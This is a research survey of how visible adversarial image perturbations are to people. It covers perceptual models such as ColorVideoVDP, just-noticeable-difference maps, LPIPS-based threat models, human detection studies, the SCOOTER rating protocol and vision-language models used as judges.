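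| Grey value | Dark room | Room lit at 500 lux |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raised to 28 | 66% | 38% |
| 128 raised to 136 | 14% | 14% |

An L∞ budget of 8 treats all four cases alike. People are also less sensitive to contrast in dim areas, so a later stage has to account for this before the percentages can measure visibility.

The display stage also converts pixels into degrees of visual angle. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next completes a cycle every two pixels, so on a screen with 60 pixels per degree it has 30 cycles per degree, which is very fine detail for the human eye. If software enlarges a small CIFAR image tenfold, the same noise has 3 cycles per degree and is much easier to see.

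HDR-VDP-3 next simulates the eye, including glare, the pupil, the ageing of the lens and the response of the light receptors. ColorVideoVDP leaves out glare but separates the image into a light–dark channel, a red–green channel and a violet–yellow channel. Both then split the image into bands of coarser and finer detail. HDR-VDP-3 also splits the image by orientation, which ColorVideoVDP skips to save computation.

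The models then adjust for contrast sensitivity, which is the reciprocal of the faintest contrast people can detect. It depends on the pattern's fineness, colour and size, and on the brightness of the background. ColorVideoVDP calculates sensitivity with a formula fitted to 19 sets of measurements. It multiplies the contrast in each band by the sensitivity for that band, so a result of about 1 means the pattern would be just detectable on a plain background.

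Few photographs have plain backgrounds, so the models also have to account for masking, the tendency of existing detail to hide a change. ColorVideoVDP calculates the visible difference at each point as

D = |C′altered − C′original|^2.264 / (1 + M)

C′ is contrast after the adjustment for sensitivity, and M grows with the contrast that the two images share nearby. M is close to zero in a clear sky. In a textured area where M is 9, the difference in contrast must be about 2.8 times larger than in the sky to produce the same D. This quantifies the result of Göpfert and colleagues, who made noise harder to notice by confining it to texture.

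When Mantiuk and colleagues fitted ColorVideoVDP to human judgements, they found that light–dark texture does very little to mask colour differences, in agreement with older experiments. Göpfert and colleagues chose where to put their noise based only on how varied the grey values were. If the model is right, their method should hide grey noise better than coloured noise.

Finally, ColorVideoVDP pools the differences into one number. It takes the root mean square across the pixels in each band, then combines the bands and colour channels with an exponent of 4. Both steps use Lp norms, applied to contrast that the model has already adjusted for sensitivity and masking.

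Taking a mean can understate how detectable a small, local change is. A difference of 10 confined to 1% of a band's pixels gets the same score as a difference of 1 everywhere. Adding a wide, unaltered border to an image lowers its score, whereas under probability summation unaltered channels do not affect the chance of detection. A mean makes sense for measuring overall quality, since a small flaw may hardly spoil a picture, but a viewer who sees the flaw has still detected the change.

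### Detection and loss of quality

Users of HDR-VDP-3 choose what it predicts. The side-by-side setting estimates what share of people would notice a difference in each part of an image. Another setting is for images that alternate every half second. A third gives a single probability that a viewer will detect any difference, but Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated it on simple stripes and discs and warn that it may be less accurate for complex images. This third setting comes closest to giving a detection probability, but its calibration is the least suitable for adversarial perturbations of photographs, which are complex images.

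The quality setting of HDR-VDP-3 and the main output of ColorVideoVDP both use a scale of just-objectionable differences, on which an unaltered image scores 10. If one version scores a point higher than another, 75% of people should judge it better. The scale assumes a bell curve, so a half-point difference corresponds to about 63% and a two-point difference to about 91%.

A one-point loss would also arise if half of viewers saw the change and the rest guessed, so it does not mean that 75% saw it. The scale also measures damage rather than change. Someone may clearly see that a photograph has become slightly warmer or sharper and still prefer it. Because the comparisons put two versions side by side, the scores cannot show how often viewers would wrongly report a change in a single untouched image.

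One approach is to convert a quality score into a detection threshold. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, placed six image distances on a common scale of human quality ratings and measured the point on that scale where people detected distortions 75% of the time. They then calculated how much rotation, shift, scaling or lighting change was needed for each distance to reach that point. None of the six matched human thresholds for all four changes. A threshold measured on one set of distortions may therefore not transfer to others, including perturbations that no quality database was designed to cover.

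Tursun and Didyk (2022), in *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery*, model detection directly, but only for flicker in peripheral vision. They divide the contrast of each component of the flicker by its measured threshold, pool the results with a Minkowski sum, and convert the total into a probability with a Weibull curve. Fitting the model to people's responses to short clips of natural video gave a pooling exponent of 1.99 and a Weibull steepness of 1.5. Probability summation requires the two to be equal, but the difference is not strong evidence against it, because only four people took part, including Tursun and Didyk, and the model ignores masking. Both values are well below the classical 3 to 4, so an exponent measured with stripes in central vision may not apply elsewhere.

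### Just-noticeable-difference maps

A just-noticeable-difference map estimates, for each pixel, the largest change that people cannot see. It requires only the original image, whereas a visible-difference predictor requires a particular altered image. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and describes two ways of making such maps.

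Models that predict whether a viewer will see a change usually treat each cause of invisibility separately and then combine them. For example, the map of allowed changes in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) accounts for background brightness and for masking, allowing larger changes where neighbouring pixels already differ sharply. It also adjusts the limits by colour, because people are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue.

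Jiang and colleagues instead try to predict the simplest version of a picture that still looks identical to the original. They break the image into components, ordered from broad structure to fine detail, and rebuild it from the first few. People judged how many components each of 500 images needed to look intact, and the model uses those judgements to estimate the number for a new image. The difference between the rebuilt image and the original is the map.

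If Ji is the map's limit for pixel i, a perturbation δ stays within the map when |δi| ≤ Ji for every pixel. This is an L∞ bound with a different budget for each pixel. Unlike a uniform budget, it can allow more noise in leaves than in sky, but it keeps the sharp boundary between allowed and disallowed perturbations. It also ignores summation across pixels, so an image can look altered even when every pixel is within its limit.

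The maps do help decide where noise should go. Jiang and colleagues used eight models to distribute noise over 20 photographs, keeping every version at nearly the same L2 distance from its original, about 13 levels per value on average. Thirty people then rated the results from 0, for no loss of quality, to −1, for a drastic loss. Average ratings ranged from −0.25 for the team's own model to −0.65 for the worst. This is further evidence that the L2 norm does not rank changes by how they look, although noise this strong was probably visible in most of the images.

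Attackers have used the maps too. *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) uses one to move adversarial noise into textured areas. It keeps only the relative sizes of the map's limits and scales them up, because noise at the original scale would rarely fool the classifier. This scaling removes any assurance the map gave that the noise would be invisible.

"Just-noticeable difference" also has a second meaning, which applies to machines. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) describes work that defines it as the largest perturbation that leaves a model's performance acceptable. This limit does not measure whether a person would notice the perturbation.

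### A network trained on human thresholds

In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams measured how much brighter or darker one object in a photograph must become before people notice, and then trained a network to reproduce those thresholds.

The 120 participants each worked with 15 photographs. In every trial they saw the original and an altered copy for five seconds, along with an outline of the changed object, and had to pick the original. A search procedure set the strength of each new change based on earlier answers. The team fitted a Weibull curve to each person's answers for each photograph, defined the threshold as the point where the curve reached 75% correct, and averaged the thresholds of everyone who had seen that photograph. The average threshold was a rise of about 17% or a fall of about 16% in the object's lightness value.

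Thresholds were lower for bright and highly textured objects. Texture can mask added noise, but the change here multiplied an object's lightness, which alters its bright parts most and also stretches its internal contrast. Participants said they looked at high-contrast spots near the object's edge. Texture can therefore hide one kind of change and expose another, so a map with a single limit per pixel cannot be right for both.

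The team had thresholds for only 295 photographs, too few to train a large network from scratch. They first trained a network to estimate the change in exposure between two versions of an image, a task that needs no human responses. They then trained it to label each pixel as visibly darkened, visibly brightened or neither, using the measured thresholds as the dividing lines. The network takes only the altered image as input, although the participants had compared that image with the original.

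How well the network predicts thresholds depends on how one reads its reported error of 0.1148. The abstract gives this as an average error in exposure stops, where one stop is a doubling or halving of exposure. The error would then be about half the typical threshold of 0.24 stops. The results table, however, describes the same number as a mean squared error. The typical error would then be its square root, 0.34 stops, which is larger than the thresholds the network was meant to predict.

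The network also learns to treat every change below the 75% point as invisible and every change above it as visible, although the experiment had produced a full psychometric function for each person and photograph. Training on those curves would have let it predict the probability of detection.

### The missing test on adversarial perturbations

A brief search found no study comparing any of these models' predictions with how often people notice adversarial perturbations. Zhang, Li and colleagues complained in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) that researchers had tested just-noticeable-difference models only on simple changes such as compression and shaped noise.

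They needed such a model because they wanted to change an image so that software would misjudge its quality while people saw no difference. Since they trusted no existing formula to identify the threshold, they generated images with different amounts of distortion and asked people whether each looked identical to its original. They counted an image as "imperceptible" if participants failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time, which still allowed for detection in a quarter of trials. Visibility usually fell as the measured distance fell, but not always, so they could not use search procedures that assume it always does.

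Researchers still rely on simpler scores. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which protects photographs from misuse by video generators, measures visibility with SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, which is based on the average squared pixel change. Its method has the lowest SSIM of the six compared, and the paper argues that SSIM and PSNR reflect human vision poorly because they penalise subtle changes of colour. The argument is plausible, and a model with separate colour channels and masking would test it better than another pixel score.

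The noise experiment by Jiang and colleagues is the closest thing to a test. They had 30 people rate the images and scored the same images with HDR-VDP-2.2, a predecessor of HDR-VDP-3. On average over the 20 photographs, HDR-VDP-2.2 ranked the eight ways of distributing noise in the same order as the people did, except that it swapped the two worst. But the experiment used strong random noise, and people rated its effect on quality instead of saying whether they noticed it.

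Some of the data for a proper test already exist. Redgrave and Czajka took the bird images for their survey from a pool of 1,000 photographs, varied enough to test whether a model can predict in which images people will notice an attack. If the survey used the pool evenly, only about three people judged each photograph at each strength, so the analysis would have to group images with similar predictions and compare the groups within a single budget, such as ε = 4. If people flagged the images with high predicted visibility more often, the model would be adding information that the norm lacks. The predicted probabilities would probably be too high, because the models assume a viewer who can see the original.

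In the arrow-key experiment, people noticed the changes around the cat's eyes at a strength of 37 and the scattered dots at 62, so a good model should predict roughly equal visibility for the two patterns at those strengths.

A model that predicts visibility well on existing attacks could still fail if attackers adapt to it. ColorVideoVDP is differentiable, so engineers can adjust an image step by step to reduce its predicted distortion. An attacker could use the same property to search for perturbations that the model rates as invisible but people can see. Zhang and colleagues warn that models of just-noticeable differences may have adversarial examples too, so a test would also need images made to deceive the model.

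## Replacing the norm with a learned image distance

Visible-difference predictors model the screen and the eye. Machine-learning researchers more often use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance introduced in 2018 that compares the internal features a neural network computes for two images. Some teams have used it in place of an Lp norm to bound the perturbations in attacks and to train models against those attacks.

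### How LPIPS compares two images

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer is a grid of locations, and at each location the network computes a list of numbers, one per channel. Each number measures how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears there. LPIPS runs both images through the same network and compares the two lists at every location. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give the squared distance between images x and y as

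d(x, y)² = Σl (1/HlWl) Σh,w ‖wl ⊙ (ĝl,h,w(x) − ĝl,h,w(y))‖²

Here ĝl,h,w is the feature vector at row h and column w of layer l, scaled to unit length. The weights wl set how much each channel counts, and ⊙ multiplies weights and differences channel by channel. Hl and Wl are the layer's height and width, so the formula averages over locations in each layer and then sums these averages across layers.

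Suppose a location has two channels with features (3, 4), which rescale to unit length as (0.6, 0.8). If a perturbation changes them to (4, 3), they rescale to (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference before weighting is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it doubles them to (6, 8), they still rescale to (0.6, 0.8), and the difference is zero. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of patterns at a location but not in their overall strength.

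LPIPS uses weights fitted to human choices. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) describes the task, in which people saw a reference image and two distorted versions and chose the version more similar to the reference. Both distortions could be obvious, so a distance that predicts these choices well may still poorly predict whether someone notices a faint change.

### A threat model with LPIPS in place of the norm

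Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, begin with an ideal. They assume a true perceptual distance and a threshold below which people cannot tell two images apart, and they allow the threshold to differ between images. Nobody can compute the true distance, so their neural perceptual threat model substitutes LPIPS without the learned weights. An altered image x̃ counts as an adversarial example if the classifier f gets it wrong and it lies within a bound ε:

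f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

Their evaluations mostly use a bound of 0.5, with features from AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet's features are never negative, so each of the five layers adds at most 2 to the squared distance, and the largest possible distance between two images is √10, or about 3.2. If a perturbation affected every location equally, a distance of 0.5 would mean turning each list of features by about 13 degrees. But because the distance averages over locations, a perturbation can also change a small patch drastically and stay within the bound. A patch whose features all changed as much as possible could cover 2.5% of every layer. In a photograph 224 pixels across, that is a square about 35 pixels wide. The real limit would be smaller, because deeper features respond to wide areas.

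Finding the worst image within an LPIPS bound is harder than within a norm bound, because the allowed region has an irregular shape. Laidlaw and colleagues devised two attacks for this search. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats the network as approximately linear near the current image, takes the step that raises the classifier's error most for a given change in LPIPS, and shrinks the perturbation if it leaves the region. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) maximises the error minus a penalty for exceeding the bound, and multiplies the penalty by ten whenever the result is still outside the region.

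Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to generate the training images. In tests on 100 of ImageNet's categories, a classifier trained this way withstood all of five conventional attacks 32.5% of the time, although it had not trained against any of them. The best classifier trained against a single conventional attack scored 12.3%, and one trained only against L∞ attacks scored 0.5%. The perceptually trained classifier was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 72.6% compared with 81.7% for L∞ training. It was also vulnerable within its own threat model, where LPA cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

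### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human judgement by showing online workers pairs of images. A worker saw one image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for one second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. Most pairs contained an original and an adversarial example. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

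There were seven attacks, each at three bounds. JPEG attacks alter the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, StAdv warps the image slightly, and ReColorAdv shifts its colours. The table gives the share of altered pairs that people called different.

| Attack (its three bounds) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4, 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200, 2,400 levels) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
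| JPEG (0.0625, 0.125, 0.25) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (0.025, 0.05, 0.1) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Detection rates vary widely among bounds with the same label, although the paper describes them as similarly perceptible. The rates range from 9% to 42% for the medium bounds and from 25% to 75% for the large ones. The training results above use the medium bounds, so they mix attacks that people seldom noticed with a recolouring attack that they noticed nearly half the time.

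Viewers' caution partly explains the low detection rates at small bounds. If viewers say "different" only when two noisy impressions differ by more than some cut-off, the L∞ detection rates and the 4.1% false-alarm rate imply a d′ of about 0.75 at 2 levels, 1.1 at 4 and 2.5 at 8. In a forced-choice test, such viewers would pick the altered image about 70%, 79% and 96% of the time. The conversion is rough because it treats all viewers and photographs alike, but d′ grows approximately in proportion to ε, with no sign of a jump.

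In the first version of the paper, the correlation between an attack's perceptibility and its average distance was 0.58 for L2, 0.68 for SSIM, and 0.81 to 0.85 for LPIPS, depending on which ordinary network supplied the LPIPS features. The final version reports 0.94 for LPIPS with AlexNet. In that version, LPIPS beat L2 even with an untrained network, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from comparing local patterns, regardless of what the network has learned.

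These correlations are weaker evidence about single images, because each data point averages over many photographs. If an attack is obvious in skies and hidden in foliage, a distance that scores both alike could still correlate perfectly with the averages. The two LPIPS-based attacks also raise a doubt about the ranking itself. Under the same cap of 0.5, people noticed PPGD's images 9% of the time and LPA's 27%. Some of this gap may arise because PPGD's images stop short of the cap. The rest would mean that perturbations with equal LPIPS distances are not equally visible.

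### From a cutoff to a curve

LPIPS replaces only the first of a norm bound's two assumptions, the one about how to measure strength, v. On this evidence it is a better measure, at least across attacks as different as noise, warping and recolouring. The second assumption, a step at ε, remains. Laidlaw and colleagues allow the ideal threshold to vary from image to image, but their attacks and training apply one bound to every image, and at that bound people noticed more than a quarter of LPA's images.

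Their own results are enough to sketch a replacement for the step. Averaging the two LPIPS-based attacks gives detection rates of 10.5%, 18% and 35% at bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A Weibull curve that starts from the false-alarm rate fits these averages closely:

P(call different) = 0.041 + 0.959 × (1 − exp(−(d/2.13)^1.25))

The curve gives 17% at a distance of 0.45 and 20% at 0.55. The threat model allows an image at the first distance and forbids one at the second, although the two values differ by only three percentage points.

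This curve is only an illustration. It is based on six detection rates, none above 45%, and uses each attack's distance cap instead of the distances its images reached. Extended to the largest possible distance of 3.2, it predicts that people would notice only about 80% of changes, which is clearly too low. It also predicts a single detection rate at a distance of 0.5 for two attacks that people noticed at very different rates.

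Fitting a usable curve requires the distance and the viewers' answers for each pair, including identical pairs. The data should include many answers from each viewer and for each pair, and the perturbation strengths should range from chance performance to near-certain detection. The best check would be to fit the curve on some attacks and predict detection rates for others. The 2,800 pairs from the human study, with about five answers each, would be a reasonable start on the lower half of the curve. Even a well-fitted curve would hold only for the task used to collect the answers, here a one-second look at each image with the original for comparison.

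### Ratings from a controlled laboratory

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, checked the eyesight of 18 people and tested them in a calibrated viewing room, rather than online on their own screens. The team applied six attack methods, at five strengths each, to twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Participants saw each altered image to the right of its original on a single monitor, from a distance of about seven times the picture's height, and rated it from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

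The team then compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen image-quality formulas, not including LPIPS. For each measure, they fitted a five-parameter S-shaped curve to predict the rating from the score. The table shows how well the fitted values correlated with the ratings, and how well each measure ranked the images before fitting.

| Measure | Correlation after fitting | Rank correlation |
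|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial perturbations are. Their data support this for L∞, the norm that benchmarks use most, but barely for L2. Only MAD ranked the images better than L2 did. PSNR tied with L2 because it is a logarithm of the average squared change, so the two rank images of the same size identically. PSNR scored better than L2 after fitting because of its logarithmic scale.

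L2 did far better here than in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, probably because the tests were very different. All six of Fezza and colleagues' attacks add noise to pixel values, and none warps or recolours the image. The noise also ran from imperceptible to very annoying, a range wide enough for almost any measure to rank the images. So how badly a norm fails depends on which changes researchers compare.

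The individual ratings could also supply a detection curve, since every rating below 5 means that a viewer saw a difference. Predicting that curve would take precision. MAD's typical error was 0.275 of a grade, and if viewers who notice a faint change rate it 4, an average that far below 5 means that more than a quarter of viewers noticed the change. The curve would lack a false-alarm rate, because all 360 images were altered and viewers knew which side the altered image was on.

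### Attacks on the metric itself

All these studies test a metric on images made to fool a classifier. An attacker who knows the metric can also search for its mistakes. LPIPS can give a large distance to a change that nobody sees, or a small distance to one that people do see.

Ghildyal and Liu looked for errors of the first type. They took 12,227 sets, each with a reference image and two distorted versions, where all the viewers had preferred the same version. They then altered the preferred version slightly until the metric ranked it as less similar to the reference than the other. These changes, which they describe as imperceptible, could reverse the rankings of every metric they tested, including LPIPS, older formulas and newer networks. Changes designed against LPIPS also worked on other metrics, even though the attack had not used those metrics' internal workings. Ghildyal and Liu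 give the example of someone who alters a copyrighted picture so that software no longer matches it to the original.

Errors of this type also leave gaps in a defence. A faint change with a large LPIPS distance falls outside the bound, so a model trained within the bound has no protection against it. Voráček and Hein's classifier shows the problem. It stores prototypes for each category and gives an image the label of the nearest one, measured by LPIPS without the weights. If the nearest prototype of the right category is at distance a and the nearest of any other category is at distance b, the triangle inequality guarantees that every image within (b − a)/2 of the original gets the same label. Voráček and Hein tighten this guarantee. On CIFAR-10, they proved that 40.5% of images keep their correct label within the LPIPS bound, compared with 9.8% under attack for perceptual adversarial training.

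The same classifier was 23% accurate against ordinary L∞ attacks with a budget of 2 levels, 2% at 4 and 0% at 8. Since the proof covers 40.5% of the images, at least 38% of all images must be covered by the proof and still have a successful attack outside the LPIPS bound at four levels, half the standard CIFAR budget. Voráček and Hein therefore call it an open question whether robustness to LPIPS attacks carries over to other kinds of attack, as the results of Laidlaw and colleagues had suggested.

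The second type of error matters more for claims of invisibility, because an attack that exploits it would count as imperceptible even though people noticed it. Ghildyal and Liu's experiment does not test for this, since they only pushed distances up. The contrast between LPA and PPGD hints that it happens. LPA searches harder, fools the classifier more often (98.4% of the time at a bound of 0.5, against 68.6% for PPGD), and produces images that people notice three times as often under the same bound.

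### More robust metrics

One response is to make the metric harder to fool. Ghildyal and Liu describe an earlier variant, E-LPIPS, that averages the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images. A perturbation tuned to one arrangement of pixels then loses much of its effect.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) takes its features from a different network, CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. The paper fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial examples, without using labels, and measures distance with the resulting features. Without further training, this distance agreed with human similarity judgements better than existing metrics. After fine-tuning on such judgements, it matched the best existing metrics and remained robust. In tests of filters for explicit images, a small perturbation completely defeated a filter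 built on a standard metric, while one built on the robust metric stayed accurate.

This is a good answer to the attacks that Ghildyal and Liu describe, but it is less clear that it helps predict whether people notice a change. In the first version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues also computed LPIPS with adversarially trained classifiers, and its correlation with perceptibility fell to between 0.61 and 0.70, about the level of SSIM. One possible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint changes, some of which people can see. CLIP models may not share this weakness, but finding out would require a test in which people say whether they notice a change at all, rather than which image is more similar.

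Adversarially training the metric also requires a definition of a small change. If that definition is a pixel norm, the norm still determines which perturbations the metric is trained to withstand.

### Reporting distances without claiming invisibility

*RAID*, the benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports image distances alongside its norm budgets. The table gives averages over all the altered images, with standard deviations in brackets. A higher SSIM means a closer match.

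| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 0.09 (0.07) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| 16 levels | 0.24 (0.13) | 0.63 (0.12) |
| 32 levels | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.47 (0.13) |

The LPIPS ranges at 8 and 16 levels overlap. An image one standard deviation above the average at 8 levels scores 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the average at 16 levels scores 0.11. If LPIPS even roughly tracks visibility, some images at the smaller budget look more altered than others at twice that budget.

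RAID still avoids calling any of the perturbations imperceptible, because a low distance shows only that the measured distortion is low. It describes the changes at 16 and 32 levels as clearly measurable and says they should be treated as bounded worst cases. This reading is right, because nobody has measured how often viewers notice a RAID image with an LPIPS of 0.09. The rates from Laidlaw and colleagues can't be used instead, because their distances leave out the learned weights and so run on a different scale, and their viewers saw every original.

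## Testing whether altered images pass as real

Some attackers can change an image as much as they like, as long as the result looks like an ordinary photograph. They can recolour a wall, for example, or have an image generator redraw the whole scene. Researchers call these attacks unrestricted because no norm bound limits how much the pixels change. Any claim that people won't notice the change therefore has to be tested on people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) report that papers proposing these attacks mostly left out human tests or ran them without adequate checks. The team designed a standard test and applied it to six attacks.

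### A definition that needs no original

Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example has three conditions. People give the altered image x′ the same label as the original x, the classifier gets x′ wrong, and people rate altered and real images as about equally real:

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a viewer's rating of how real an image looks, E is the average rating, and Δ is a tolerance that the researcher sets. The real images represent the whole collection the attacker started from, so viewers don't need to see an altered image beside its original. An attacker can turn a red car green and still meet the condition if the green car looks just as plausible.

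Whether an altered image passes as real depends on the collection it is compared with. Many ImageNet photographs are old and badly lit, so an altered image with the same faults can pass among them, even if it would look odd in a modern album.

### The rating task

Participants come from the recruitment service Prolific and take about 18 minutes to complete the study. They first read digits in five colour-vision test images, because many of the attacks change colours. They then read about common kinds of editing and must pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The team edited these practice images by hand so that participants do not learn the signs of any particular attack.

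In the main task, each person rates 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real, drawn at random from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and fifty are altered by a single attack. With random draws, a participant would on average see fewer than one photograph in both its real and altered versions. The other six are attention checks: three are severely corrupted, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded.

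In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype that used a slider from −100 to +100. They preferred graded answers because a forced yes or no could give the same score to an attack that barely convinces viewers and one that convinces them completely.

### Why a missing difference proves nothing

A non-significant difference between the average ratings does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The same is true of a chance score in a small sample.

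Fazlija and colleagues therefore use two one-sided tests, a standard form of equivalence test. Let D be the average rating of real images minus that of altered images, and let the margin be 0.2. One test can rule out D ≥ 0.2, where altered images look clearly less real. The other can rule out D ≤ −0.2, where altered images look more real than real ones, which someone could also detect. The researcher concludes that the images are equivalent only if the tests rule out both ranges.

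Two imaginary studies with the same gap show how this differs from the ordinary test.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Gap D | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary test for a difference | p = 0.50, no significant difference | p = 0.001, significant difference |
| Test to rule out D ≥ 0.2 | p = 0.25, equivalence not shown | p < 0.001, equivalence shown |

The small study supports no conclusion at all. The large one shows that a difference exists and that it is smaller than the margin.

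The gap and its standard error come from a mixed-effects model, which can allow for some people rating more harshly than others and some images looking stranger than others. Treating all the ratings as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

To choose the margin, the team simulated 50 million groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of real images varied most in the first experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. A margin of ±0.2 covers this variation.

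This procedure estimates how much an average rating varies between groups of raters, not how large a gap would help an attacker or a defender. It probably underestimates this variation, because groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 or 74 people overlap heavily. The margin is fairly strict in practice. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.16, or about 55% correct in a forced-choice test.

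### Six attacks, none equivalent to real images

Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The table shows the share of photographs for which each attack fooled the classifier, and the average ratings from 346 participants.

| Attack | Method | Success | Altered | Real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours each region with colours from real scenes | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
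| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions with a colourising network | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | Alters a diffusion model's internal version of the image | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Searches among images the diffusion model can produce | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | Generates a version that keeps the original's meaning | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

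AdvPP came closest to passing. Its images averaged −0.52 and the real images in the same experiment averaged 0.59, a gap of 1.11, which is more than five times the margin of 0.2. In the test to rule out a true gap D ≥ 0.2, the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap no larger than the one observed if D were exactly 0.2. It was 1.000 for all six attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues base their conclusion on this test's failure to reach significance. Relying on that alone would repeat the mistake they warn against, because a very small study would also fail to reach significance. But a p-value this close to 1 means that a gap as large as the one observed would almost never occur if the true gap were 0.2. The data therefore show that people could tell these images from real ones.

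The ratings of real images also changed with the attack. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 alongside the four attacks that were easier to spot, but only 0.72 alongside ACA and 0.59 alongside AdvPP. Participants also took about 23 minutes in the ACA and AdvPP experiments, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. People seem to become more suspicious of real images when the altered ones are harder to spot. The rating of altered images alone is therefore a poor way to compare attacks. For example, SemanticAdv's images scored slightly higher than ACA's, but ACA had a smaller gap between the ratings of real and altered images.

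The team later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which is built to fool classifiers it has no access to. Fifty more people rated its images −0.52 on average and real images 0.49. The gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven but still far outside the margin. The attack fooled the target classifier on only 3.6% of photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues' averages suggest that the attacks that were more successful against the classifier also tended to be easier to see. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between the success rate and the rating gap is 0.82. This conflicts with their conclusion that success does not correlate with imperceptibility. Seven attacks are few, but one would expect this kind of trade-off against a well-defended model.

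### GPT-4o as a judge

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so the team also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as a cheaper alternative to human raters. They gave it much the same instructions and had it rate every image separately, which cost about $5 for a full set of 2,966. The table compares its ratings with people's. The last column combines eight image-quality measures into one score, where higher means closer to real.

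| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Altered images GPT-4o rated as modified | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 3.31 | 95% | 31 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90% | 19 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 89% | 21 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89% | 21 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61% | 11 |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29% | 17 |

GPT-4o rated 96% of real images as real but only 29% of AdvPP images as modified. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that it struggles to detect such images and recommend it only as a first screen. But a low hit rate with few false alarms can also come from a strict threshold for calling an image modified. Even if every real image it did not rate as real counts as a false alarm, its sensitivity (d′) for AdvPP is about 1.2.

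The corresponding figure for people is roughly 0.9, if the AdvPP ratings were about as spread out as those in all six experiments together. Pooling people who use the scale differently makes their figure too low, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4o is better than people at telling altered images from real ones. It does suggest that the model's main weakness on AdvPP was its criterion. Its average ratings also put the six attacks in nearly the same order as people's, except that it rated DiffAttack the most obvious. Anyone who uses a model to screen images should therefore check the gap between its ratings of real and altered images, as well as the share it flags.

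### Newer vision-language models

Nobody appears to have published results for a newer model on the SCOOTER images, but tests on wholly generated pictures suggest the GPT-4o results are out of date. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) had six models judge whether single faces were real or generated. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

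In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same task that 1,667 adults had done, with almost the same portraits. The best models detected AI-generated portraits better than adults in their twenties did. Those adults had a d′ of about 2.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.1 and Claude Fable 5 reached 3.4.

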